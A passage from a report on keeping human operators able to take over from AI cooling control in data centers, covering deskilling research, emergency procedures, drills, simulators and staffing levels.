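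When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the plant. Bainbridge therefore argues that the operator needs above-average skill and a lighter workload than usual. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. She thought this showed how much people value their skill. Running the plant manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

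Her paper is an argument with brief references to earlier studies, so an employer can't learn from it how quickly each ability declines. Later experiments provide some numbers, though most tested people over minutes or hours.

### Taking over after minutes of watching

People who have been watching a task often respond worse to a failure than people who have been controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules. When the system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide what to do and understood the situation less well than those who had kept some control.

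Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty university students had to eliminate boxes moving across a screen before the boxes reached the center. In some ten-minute trials, the computer handed the students full control for one minute at three random moments. In others, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what was happening.

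While the automation worked, the students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out, and fewer when the computer helped choose. This is only weak evidence for letting operators choose a cooling plant's settings, because the students could judge the boxes at a glance, while an operator can't compare thousands of settings.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved people's performance while the automation worked, but worsened it when the automation failed and they had to resume the task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34, across nine studies, when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after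 the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest when the software went from analyzing information to choosing actions, although few of the experiments tested takeover across that boundary.

Google's cooling software crossed this boundary when it began recommending settings, before it had direct control. Ordinary building management systems, which follow fixed rules, had crossed it long before. Autonomous control may therefore reduce operators' awareness less than the experiments suggest, because most operators already spent much of their shift out of the control loop.

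Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces. The experiments can show that people are disoriented after watching briefly, but not how years of supervision affect a skill.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening in the plant. This evidence comes closest to the conditions in a cooling plant, because trained staff were managing pumps, valves and pressures in a large industrial system.

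Wickens and colleagues object that a valve failed while the automation kept working and helping the crews. In the awareness test, operators had to identify which readings were important, which they could do without knowing the readings themselves. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

A data center can have either kind of failure. If a chiller breaks down while the AI keeps working, the nuclear result is mildly reassuring. But in the design that Google's engineers described in a patent application, the AI gives up control when equipment fails. Operators would then have to handle the broken equipment without the AI's help, which the nuclear experiment didn't test.

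### What airline pilots lost and kept

Pilots provide better evidence of what happens to a skill after years of little use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, although only two of them practiced at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, turned off. With both off, the pilots missed 15% of their assigned speeds while arriving at the airport, compared with 8% on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance.

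Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. They still knew how to tune the navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also gave each pilot three faulty instrument readings, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned about them:

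| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't check another instrument or act in time. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling readings in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

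In one study, pilots reported their thoughts about every two minutes during normal flight. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Following along with the automation may preserve skill, or more diligent pilots may both concentrate and navigate better.

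Casner and colleagues had no test results from before the pilots began using automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Still, they cite a 1971 study with a similar pattern, in which people who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills much better than their cognitive ones.

The same split seems likely in data centers. An operator who changes over pumps every month will probably still do it well in an emergency, but may forget to compare a suspicious temperature on the screen with the gauge on the pipe.

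### Doctors before and after AI

The comparison is more direct in medicine, because researchers can measure the same doctors before and after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. They asked whether doctors who regularly used AI got worse at examinations without it.

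Their study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. It also lists differences in the patients, the season or a wider trend as other possible explanations, because the examinations were not randomly assigned.

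*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but the improvement over the first phase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

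The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results are uncertain enough that either group could have had a real drop of about five percentage points, close to the six points in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish drop may reflect a reliance on AI that fades once doctors stop using it.

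An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another colonoscopy study a "reassuring signal", so the evidence from medicine remains mixed. That evidence is also a poor guide to how fast operators might lose the ability to take over a plant, because these doctors did the same task throughout the studies, with or without AI, while an operator can go years without facing a major cooling failure.

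### Does having minutes instead of seconds help?

Bainbridge thought the division of work should depend on how fast a failure develops. A failure that takes only a few seconds needs an automatic response, but if the process can wait several minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening. By this standard, operators' skill matters mainly in failures where a water loop or storage tank keeps the servers cool for minutes or longer.

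In a slow cooling failure, a facility operator has time to open the emergency operating procedure (EOP), read the gauges and call a more experienced colleague, which makes up for some forgotten knowledge. A pilot close to a stall doesn't have that time, so the results for pilots may overstate how badly operators would do in this kind of failure.

But an operator can run out of time before they understand the plant. In Microsoft's Sydney failure, by the rough estimate given earlier, restarting the chillers in the best order might have restored enough cooling about 13 minutes before the first storage alarms. An operator who first needed 15 to 30 minutes to understand the plant could have used up that margin, unless they did so during the hour the team took to reach the roof.

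More time doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis either. Staff at CyrusOne's data center near Chicago had most of a day to respond, but their first attempts made the failure worse. Written procedures help mainly with faults that someone foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence when the instructions don't fit.

### Reasons to expect less skill loss

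Operators can learn from AI as well as lose skills to it. Google's staff picked up some better practices from the AI's recommendations. A controller that tries settings the old rules never used also shows operators how the plant behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Operators would learn more if they predicted the result before looking at it, since Bainbridge warns that people who only follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves.

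Much of the work also stays the same, and people doing maintenance learn where the valves are and what a healthy pump sounds like. This knowledge helps them diagnose problems too, so hands-on and mental skills are probably less separate in a plant room than in a cockpit.

Routine breaks from AI control would also help. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Merck's plants already spent almost four hours a day without AI, though mostly under the fixed rules.

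Supervisors might also use their freed time for drills or to study how the plant responds, but this is far from certain. Casner and colleagues note that cockpit automation was supposed to give pilots more time to follow the flight, and many of them thought about something else. Supervisors may also lose the free time, since Kaber and Endsley say that companies often automate to reduce workload and then cut staff. An owner who justifies AI control partly by lower labor costs can't also count on those hours for practice.

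### A study that could measure it

None of the published accounts of AI cooling from Google, Phaidra, Meta or the Trane trials includes a test of operators' skills, though companies may have run such tests privately. Until someone publishes one, it is reasonable to infer from other jobs either that AI control weakens data center operators' skills or that it doesn't.

A useful study would time operators as they took over a plant, at sites with and without autonomous control, and repeat the tests every year. It would score the four abilities separately, because a single overall time could hide a decline in one of them:

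| Ability | Possible test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work | Start a standby chiller from its own panel | Time taken and wrong steps |
| Diagnosis | Find out why the pumps in a simulated plant won't restart | Time to the right cause and wrong repairs tried |
| Knowledge of the current state | Cover the screens mid-shift and ask what is running and how temperatures are changing | Share of correct answers |
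| Judgment about overriding | Review 20 AI decisions, some of them dangerous | Dangerous decisions stopped and good ones stopped by mistake |

The last test would need to count both approvals of dangerous decisions and rejections of sound ones, since an operator who rejected everything would stop every dangerous decision. In the takeover tests, the AI should sometimes fail on its own and sometimes along with a machine, which would settle the objection to the nuclear experiment. The researchers could use a digital twin for the riskier faults and live equipment for the hands-on work.

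Sites that choose AI may have newer equipment or better staff, so simply comparing their operators with those at other sites could mislead. A company that plans to install AI at many sites could choose the order at random and test all operators before the first installation. The sites still waiting would be the comparison group. If operators at both sets of sites got worse at the same rate, AI control would be an unlikely cause.

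The study wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose takeover times vary with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-minute difference. The usual formula gives the number of operators in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 40

Operators at the same site share training and managers, so their results would be similar. With five operators per site and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues, the study would need about 72 operators in each group, from roughly 15 sites. The 8 minutes and the 0.2 are guesses that a pilot study would have to check. Even so, this study would be far more practical than one designed to detect a halving of serious outages, which would need 1,100 site-years per group.

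Yearly tests would also give the operators practice, which could hide the decline in skill that the researchers want to measure. To limit this effect, the researchers could change the faults each year and leave some operators untested until the end.

Data center companies could also pool the results of their existing drills. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a database of how licensed operators perform in training scenarios, alongside results from controlled experiments. Pooled drill results would be less rigorous than a trial but would cover many more people and failures.

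The study should report new and experienced operators separately. If Bainbridge is right, people who once ran the plant themselves will lose their skills slowly, while those hired after the AI took over may never acquire them. A site's average could hide the newer operators' lack of skill for years, until the experienced operators retired.

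## How do facility teams practise taking over?

Most data centers test their backup power by cutting mains power at least once a year, but this mainly tests automatic equipment. Operators can practice manual takeover by talking through an emergency operating procedure (EOP), walking through it at the plant, or running some of the equipment by hand. No data center company seems to have published a schedule for running its cooling manually, or evidence that drills shorten recovery.

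### What goes into an emergency procedure

An emergency operating procedure should stabilise the plant before staff attempt a repair. *How planning reduces the impact of outages* (Heslin, 2019) recommends as little physical intervention as possible. In a sample procedure for a faulty air handler, staff start by isolating the unit, checking that the backups work and notifying the people on the escalation list.

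Heslin says a site usually needs 20 to 40 emergency operating procedures (EOPs), based on the single points of failure in its own plant. Typical triggers include a failed chiller, a loss of chilled water, and a loss of controls that forces staff to operate equipment manually. Losing the building management system (BMS) is another trigger, mainly because the site may lose its alarms too.

The steps for taking over need to be short, because people can't keep long instructions in mind during an emergency, and they need to make clear who does what. Weinschenk (2025), in *Error-proof emergency communications for facility teams*, advises teams to assign roles before the shift and to build "go/no-go" checkpoints into procedures, where everyone stops to confirm that it is safe to continue. The person receiving an instruction repeats it, the person giving it confirms, and the receiver reports back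 when the job is done. A reply of "got it" isn't enough, because it could mean that someone has heard the instruction or that they have carried it out.

Suppose an air-cooled site has four chillers and needs three. Chillers 1, 2 and 3 are running, and the AI stopped chiller 4 ten minutes ago. Then the site loses its link to the AI, and chiller 2 trips. A short procedure for this double failure might look like this, with invented temperatures and times:

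| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The "AI link lost" alarm and a chiller trip occur within 30 minutes of each other. |
| Roles | The lead stays at the BMS screen and keeps time. The second operator takes a radio to the chillers. |
| Immediate actions | The lead switches the plant to local control, clears any remaining AI commands and reads out the chilled-water temperature. Nobody resets chiller 2. |
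| Go/no-go check | Both operators confirm that the pumps and the other two chillers are running. If not, they switch to the procedure for loss of chilled water. |
| Switching | The second operator opens chiller 4's valves, checks the flow gauge, closes chiller 2's valves and starts chiller 4 from its own panel. They may bypass the site's restart timer but not the chiller's built-in protection. |
| Result check | The water leaving chiller 4 should be getting colder within five minutes. |
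| Limits for shedding load | At 12 °C, the server team stops low-priority work. At 15 °C, it shuts down the remaining servers in the hall. |
| Escalation | The lead calls the duty engineer and warns the server team at once. If chiller 4 isn't running within ten minutes, the lead calls the chiller contractor. |
| Return to normal | The plant stays on local control until temperatures have been steady for an hour and the duty engineer approves the AI's return. |

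The shutdown limit has to be lower than the water temperature at which the chillers will not start. In Sydney, the water got hotter than that before Microsoft shut down the servers.

Separate procedures for the two faults could fail here. Under the procedure for losing the AI, operators would probably let the fixed rules take over, and under the one for a failed chiller, they would check that the standby had started. But if the site has a two-hour restart timer like the one in the Trane trials, the BMS won't start chiller 4 for another 110 minutes. The operators could follow both procedures correctly while the water kept getting warmer. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted by iTnews, the company's procedure in Sydney also worked poorly at scale.

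A site with 30 emergency operating procedures (EOPs) has 435 pairs of emergencies, far too many to write a procedure for each. An EOP that starts from a symptom, such as chilled water above 10 °C, can cover many combinations of causes. Heslin's list already includes some symptom-based EOPs, such as the one for a high-temperature alarm.

The procedure should also explain how the automation behaves. *AI-generated operating procedures carry a safety risk* (Weinschenk, 2025) describes a 2017 failure at GitLab, a software company, where staff used a tool that could look unresponsive while still working. Their instructions didn't mention this, so they assumed it had failed, tried to fix the problem manually and accidentally deleted the main database. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know that the local fallback waits 15 minutes before taking over might start changing settings during the handover.

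Many data centers don't keep their emergency operating procedures (EOPs) up to date or within easy reach, according to Uptime Institute's *Effective EOPs* (2024). FacilitiesNet's *Develop Site-Specific Emergency Operating Procedures For Critical Facilities* recommends keeping a paper copy on site and a backup elsewhere, and reviewing the procedures at least once a year. In an AI-controlled plant, they would also need a review whenever someone changes the AI's limits or the fallback rules.

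Language models can draft these procedures, but Weinschenk warns that they may leave out a detail that only one site uses, even if that site added it after an accident. Writing the procedures also teaches new staff how the plant's systems affect each other, and experienced staff refresh their skills when they walk through the draft. A site that hands this work to AI loses some of that practice.

### Tabletop exercises and walk-throughs

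In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through an imagined failure. Someone might say that the chilled water has reached 12 °C and the contractor is two hours away, then ask who can order the servers shut down. Heslin recommends including the facility, server and network teams and their managers, so that they can check escalation procedures, spare parts and who can authorise spending. The exercise costs little and puts no equipment at risk, but it can't uncover equipment faults such as a seized valve.

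JLL, the property company that CyrusOne hired to run its facilities, describes walk-through drills in its guide *How to train data center facilities teams for emergencies*. A supervisor takes staff to the equipment and leads them through the emergency operating procedure (EOP) without letting them touch anything. In one example, moving a breaker takes two people but only one technician is on site, so a security guard has to help and therefore practices the procedure too.

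Walk-throughs can also expose a wrong valve number or a locked door, but they can't show how the plant responds. An operator who has done ten may still not know how quickly the water cools after a chiller starts.

Weinschenk suggests building communication problems into drills, for example by leaving it unclear who is in charge. For an AI-controlled plant, the supervisor could also give the operators a wrong temperature and see whether anyone checks the gauge.

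Published guidance rarely says how often to hold these drills. The voluntary *Advisory Guidelines for Resilience and Security of Data Centres* (2025), from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, call for "regular testing and exercise" without giving an interval. JLL recommends regular skills assessments for experienced engineers, with further training based on the results.

### Cutting the power to a live site

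The most complete of the common tests is to cut the mains power and see whether the site keeps running. Teams usually do this for the first time during commissioning, when a new building is tested before it goes into service. ACHR News' *Loss of power response testing* says it is one of the last commissioning tests because it involves every system connected to the generators, including cooling.

Commissioning is also a good time to practice manual takeover, because heaters can stand in for the servers and nobody loses service if the cooling stops. But Mission Critical's *The greatest risks for critical facilities are often ignored* says that few, if any, of the facility staff typically get to operate the equipment during these tests. Manufacturers may offer training afterwards, but it is rarely specific to the site, and a new team doesn't retain much of it.

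Many owners repeat the power test later. Uptime Institute's *Are utility companies needed for pull-the-plug testing?* (2023) describes a 2023 survey in which more than 70% of organizations said they did so, roughly 95% of them at least once a year. Some test more often. In 2009, an operator on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers described moving live sites onto generators every month or two, on weekday mornings with plenty of staff present, and cutting the power completely about once a year.

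Vantage Data Centers' *Pulling the plug* (2017) describes one of these tests. On April 26, 2017, the company cut power to its whole campus in Santa Clara, California, and nearly 30 generators started. Small teams with radios stood at every electrical switch and key piece of cooling equipment. Each team knew how many seconds to wait for the automatic response and what to do by hand if it didn't come. The test exposed a bad breaker and a generator problem, but no customer lost service and temperatures hardly changed.

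The power transfer took almost half as long as before because engineers had spent six months improving the switchgear's timing, not because the staff had practised. The teams learned exactly when to step in, which is useful, but they got little practice at doing so because nobody had to intervene when a test went to plan. They also had extra colleagues and advance notice, which a night shift would not have in a real failure.

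Meta goes further by cutting power to whole regions, each a group of data centers, without preparing its software first. *Lights out, systems on* (Meta, 2026) describes how the company started with regions not yet in service and test copies of live ones, then moved to its newest and smallest live regions, and finally to large ones. Meta accepted brief errors and some failed racks, but not lost data or permanent damage to the facility. Engineers waited about as long as they would in a real incident before redirecting work away from the affected region. The account is mostly about software, so it gives little evidence of how well facility staff would handle a cooling failure.

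One objection to testing is that it can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Uptime Institute's *Engine-generator maintenance procedures* reports that resistance to full tests frustrated many participants at a roundtable. An Uptime consultant told them that cutting the power increases the risk to the servers unless staff have tested the generators beforehand. Another poster on the NANOG mailing list accepted that anyone who tests with live servers will "lose now and then", but preferred a failure to happen while mains power was still available.

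Suppose, as a rough example, that a site's backup power has a hidden fault in one year out of ten, and the mains fail in one year out of five. Without tests, the two coincide about once in 50 years. If a yearly test always finds the fault, and staff restore the mains in time four times out of five, the tests will also cause an outage about once in 50 years. The site has as many outages either way, but those during tests should be much shorter, because the mains are available and people are standing by. Shorter outages may not be enough to justify the tests for a customer who can't tolerate even a brief interruption.

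Testing cooling takes more care, because restoring power doesn't immediately cool the water. Staff could stop one chiller on a cool night, leave the pumps running, keep the standby chiller from starting automatically and have an operator start it by hand. They would first agree on a temperature at which to end the test. Stopping coolant to live liquid-cooled racks would be a poor drill, since the processors could slow down before anyone reached a pump.

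### Running the cooling by hand

Regularly running the facility by hand would give operators practice that power tests don't. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, recommends manual drills for all staff, whatever their skill or job, but doesn't name a data center that schedules them.

Operators could practise taking over in stages. They might first turn off the AI and predict what the fixed rules will do. They could then choose the setpoints themselves, and later run one chiller and its pumps from the equipment's own panels. A colleague would watch the temperatures throughout and return the plant to automatic control if any got too close to a limit.

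Practising without the AI for an hour a week would add very little to the energy bill. If the AI saves 10% in a chiller plant that draws 170 kW, an hour without it wastes about 17 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff time and the risk of a mistake matter more, and both are easier to justify on a cool day with a spare chiller available.

No published study seems to compare recovery times before and after such drills, or between sites that hold them and sites that don't. Uptime Institute's finding that its members had less downtime is about how often outages happen, not how quickly staff end them. Companies could start to fill this gap by timing each step in drills and comparing those times with the ones from the next real failure.

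### What a training simulator needs

Some emergencies are too dangerous to practice on a live plant, so a simulator is the obvious alternative. But software that accurately predicts energy use may be a poor tool for training people:

| Element | Typical energy model | Training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | None | Dozens within seconds, most of them consequences of one fault |
| Sensors | Show the simulated temperature | Can show 7 °C when the water is at 12 °C |
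| Valves | Move as commanded | Can report "open" while stuck shut |
| Time | Moves in steps of several minutes | Runs in real time, with no pause while the trainee thinks |
| Controls | Values in a file | The site's own BMS screens, equipment panels and hand switches |

Google's 2026 failure in the Netherlands would make a good exercise. The trainee would have to work out, without a timely temperature alarm, that the pump switches needed turning from "auto" to "hand". There is no reason to include those switches in an energy model, because they don't affect power use on a normal day.

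The simulator also needs to reproduce accurately how the plant behaves in a failure. If the simulated chillers always restart, however warm the water is, trainees will learn that they have more time than they really do. A model built from ordinary operating data could easily have this flaw, since the data may not include any failed restarts.

Some signs of trouble don't appear on a screen. Data center managers told Weinschenk about staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes during inspections that they missed visible leaks and smelly, swollen batteries. Staff therefore need practice in the plant room as well as simulator sessions.

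### Simulators for people and twins for AI

Most commercial training simulators that resemble real control rooms for data center staff cover electrical equipment. The switchgear maker Russelectric sells one with two touchscreens, one showing the same operator panel as the real switchgear and the other controlling the simulation (ReachFMS, *Simulator Trains Personnel on the Automatic Operation of Russelectric Switchgear*, 2016). Industry Today's *Russelectric Offers Customized Switchgear Simulators* says the company adapts the simulator to each customer's system and that customers can use it to test their emergency procedures. Schneider Electric's *Digital twin* (2022) describes a training simulator in which operators rehearse emergencies on a digital twin of a site's electrical system that uses live data.

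For cooling, the products are mostly courses. EON Reality's *Cooling System Malfunction & Thermal Runaway Response* combines virtual or augmented reality with simulation to teach trainees to diagnose and respond to cooling failures. Interplay Learning's *Drive Workforce Readiness with Immersive Data Center Training* (2026) advertises 3D simulations for practising fault-finding. DatacenterDynamics' *VARceti launches VR/AR technical training program for data centers* reports that an earlier virtual-reality product was billed as "a flight simulator for data centers". However, JLL says businesses have not yet widely adopted the technology. None of the training companies seems to have published a test of whether trainees restore a real plant faster.

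Published digital twins of cooling plants are mostly used to train or check AI controllers rather than to train staff. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to train controllers and check their actions, and Naug and colleagues use theirs to train and compare controllers. Meta and Phaidra have also trained controllers in simulation. In *AI-accelerated digital twins*, O'Brien (2026) reviews newer examples for power systems, equipment design and cooling, none of which is for training staff. O'Brien adds that few data center operators use engineering simulations in their daily work.

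This is a small sample, and research on AI control naturally features twins built for AI. Companies may also have private simulators for their staff. Still, the pattern seems clear for cooling, though the electrical products show that a twin can also be used to train people. Adapting a controller's twin would avoid modeling the pipes and chillers again, but someone would have to add faults, alarms and screens, and make it run in seconds instead of minutes.

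Power grids are well ahead of data centers in simulator training. The first training simulator for grid operators appeared in 1977, just before a blackout in New York City prompted the local utility to install one, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel (2023). The rules of all large grids now require simulator training. For data centers, the biggest obstacles are probably the cost of a custom simulator and the lack of any requirement to have one. Mission Critical points out that site-specific training is also harder to provide because every data center is different, whereas aircraft and ships come in a limited number of models. But every grid is different too, and grid operators still train on simulators.

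### How long does simulator training last?

The clearest measurement of how long the benefit of simulator training lasts comes from medicine. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared groups of emergency doctors who had trained on a simulator for procedures they rarely perform on children. Performance was 15% lower six months after training than just after it. It then held steady for some time, but by four years it was no better than that of doctors without the training. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

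Other medical studies differ on how fast skills fade. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports that some found no loss after 14 months, while others found a decline after six. For facility operators, the closest match to these rarely performed procedures is probably diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, not the hands-on work they do every week.

It is also uncertain how well simulator training prepares people for surprises. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* notes that pilots still make errors in unexpected events after extensive simulator training. It cites a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, in which the crew wrongly responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends training with varied and unexpected scenarios.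 For a cooling team, that would mean varying which machine fails, which sensor is faulty and the time of day, instead of rehearsing the same chiller trip every year.

If operators forget about as fast as those doctors, a site might want to practice each emergency twice a year. With 30 EOPs and five shift crews, that comes to 300 drills a year, or more than one a week for each crew. Few sites could manage this on top of their maintenance, so most would have to choose which emergencies to practice. Restarting chillers after a failed automatic restart should be a high priority, because there is often enough water to keep the site cool while a crew carries out the procedure, but not while they learn it.

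## How many trained people must a data center have?

Owners mostly decide how many trained people a data center has. The UK has no legal minimum, and Singapore's new data center law doesn't seem to set one either. Voluntary standards often specify one or two qualified people on site at all hours, and keeping two there takes a team of about ten. More than half of owners and operators now struggle to fill these jobs, which is part of the appeal of automation.

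### What the law requires

The UK designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, giving them the same status as water and energy, but the designation brought no rules about staffing. According to the government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that for sites with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. They would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could inspect them and interview staff. The policy paper mentions no minimum headcount and no license for individual operators, though a later code of practice could address staffing. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications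 challenges* (2026) reports that the Bill was still in Parliament in late November and that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on December 7.

One of its duties would help fill the gap in near-miss records. Data centers would have to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, as well as those that did. For example, the regulator might learn of a night shift that restarted its chillers just in time.

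Singapore passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers are large enough to need a license. License holders must have plans to keep essential operations going during disruptions, and the law covers recovery from fire, flood, power cuts and misconfigured systems. The law licenses the facility or the cloud company, not the people who run the plant. Lee mentions no staffing minimum, but the government is still writing the detailed codes. It also plans to set PUE requirements for sites of 3 MW or more, so Singapore may soon have a numerical standard for energy efficiency without a minimum number of staff.

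Older laws affect staffing indirectly. Many governments license trades such as electrical work, and labor law can limit night shifts. In a 2023 Uptime Institute survey, 22% of respondents in Asia-Pacific reported shifts of more than ten hours, compared with 13% in Europe. Uptime attributes part of such differences to regional rules.

Customers and insurers can also demand more than the law does. Some prospective tenants avoided CyrusOne partly because they wanted it to have more of its own staff on hand. Their contracts with data centers are usually private, so it is hard to tell how many include a staffing clause.

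### What the voluntary standards ask for

Uptime Institute rates a data center's equipment from Tier I, the most basic, to Tier IV, where the failure of one machine should not interrupt the servers. Its companion standard covers how people run the site. The first edition, *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010), includes a requirement for at least one qualified employee on site around the clock and a stricter requirement for two on every shift. The requirements increase with the Tier. Van Loo recommends one to two qualified operators at all times for Tiers III and IV.

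Owners follow this standard only if they want the certificate or find the advice useful. Since 2014, a certificate has lasted three years at the Gold level, two at Silver and one at Bronze, according to Uptime Institute.

The training rules cover emergency operating procedures (EOPs) but allow "formal classroom, operational demonstrations, and/or shift drills", so a site could apparently comply without any hands-on practice. Other rules call for a program to requalify staff, and for the members of each shift to qualify both individually and as a team.

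None of the staffing or training rules requires proof that staff can run the plant without automatic control. The closest requirement is to keep a written copy of the automation's sequences of operation. An operator could use it to predict what the fixed rules will do, which would help during a fallback but much less if the building management system (BMS) has failed. This edition appeared eight years before Google announced direct AI control, and later editions may differ.

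Uptime Institute offers a separate Management and Operations assessment for sites without a Tier rating. Its *Management and Operations Guideline* calls for "enough qualified in-house staff and/or vendor support" but gives no number. Omitting a number makes sense because sites vary so much, but the assessor then has to judge how many people are enough. An owner can also count contractors, who may be hours away when the cooling fails.

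Other standards cover operations too. BICSI (2024), an association for people who design and install communications systems, publishes ANSI/BICSI 009, which includes routine, maintenance and emergency procedures. It costs $235, so customers must pay to check what a site that claims to follow it has promised. The TIA, a telecommunications industry group, publishes TIA-942, which rates facilities from 1 to 4, and says the latest edition clarifies the requirements for remote operation. The European standard EN 50600 and the international standard ISO/IEC 22237 also have parts on management and operations.

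The trade press is more definite about staffing numbers. Mission Critical's *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage* argues that one person can't safely do most tasks alone, has to wait for help in many incidents, and can make matters worse by not waiting. This is opinion, unsupported by outage data, but a lone operator clearly can't follow a procedure that requires a second person's confirmation.

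### From posts to people

A post staffed around the clock requires 168 hours of work a week. Covering it takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40), assuming no one takes holiday, falls ill or attends training.

Suppose each person is paid for 2,080 hours a year and spends 320 of them, or eight weeks, on leave, sickness and training. That leaves 1,760 hours on shift:

people per post = 8,760 hours in a year ÷ 1,760 ≈ 5

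Two posts therefore need about ten people. Mission Critical's *Critical facility operations* gives the same minimum for keeping two operators present. It suggests that a company that can survive an occasional interruption may manage with five to seven operators on a single weekday shift, which would leave nobody on site for about three-quarters of the week.

The same sum gives the cost of a bigger shift:

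| People on shift | Team for cover at all hours | Team for 12-hour nights only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 35 | 17.5 |

Going from three people on shift to seven, as Microsoft temporarily did at night in Sydney, therefore takes about ten more employees for the nights alone and 20 for all hours. A team of three can send one pair to the machines while the third person watches the BMS screen, and a team of seven can send three pairs. At 12 minutes per chiller, roughly the pace in Sydney, one pair would take more than two and a half hours to restart 13 chillers, and three pairs would take about an hour.

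Longer shifts don't reduce the number of people needed if everyone still works 40 hours a week on average. Twelve-hour shifts reduce handovers from three a day to two, but make staff more tired. In 2025, a fifth of owners and operators reported that their shifts typically last more than ten hours.

Vacancies soon lead to overtime. If a team of 15 covering three posts loses two people, the rest must work about 15% more hours, above the 10% that Van Loo advises. If a team of five covering one post loses one person, the rest must work 24% more hours.

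These sums cover only the staff needed to be present on shift. Van Loo's method adds the yearly hours of maintenance, contractor supervision and project work for each trade, then divides the total by the hours one person can work. Shift duties rarely fill a whole shift, so operators can do some of the maintenance in between. Ron Davis of Uptime told Data Center Dynamics that there is no reliable rule of thumb, and that he couldn't judge whether Sydney needed three people or seven without doing the calculation. He added that a well-designed drill might have shown beforehand that more staff were needed. That is a good reason to time drills with the real night shift, since a calculation based on maintenance hours doesn't show how many chillers may need restarting at once.

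### Present but not qualified

A fully staffed shift may still have nobody who can run the plant. Van Loo describes a data center with two or three people on duty at all hours, more than Uptime usually sees. Only two people on the staff were qualified to operate the equipment. Working 1,760 hours a year each, they could cover only 40% of the year even if their shifts never overlapped. When the others found a problem on their rounds, they had to call someone in.

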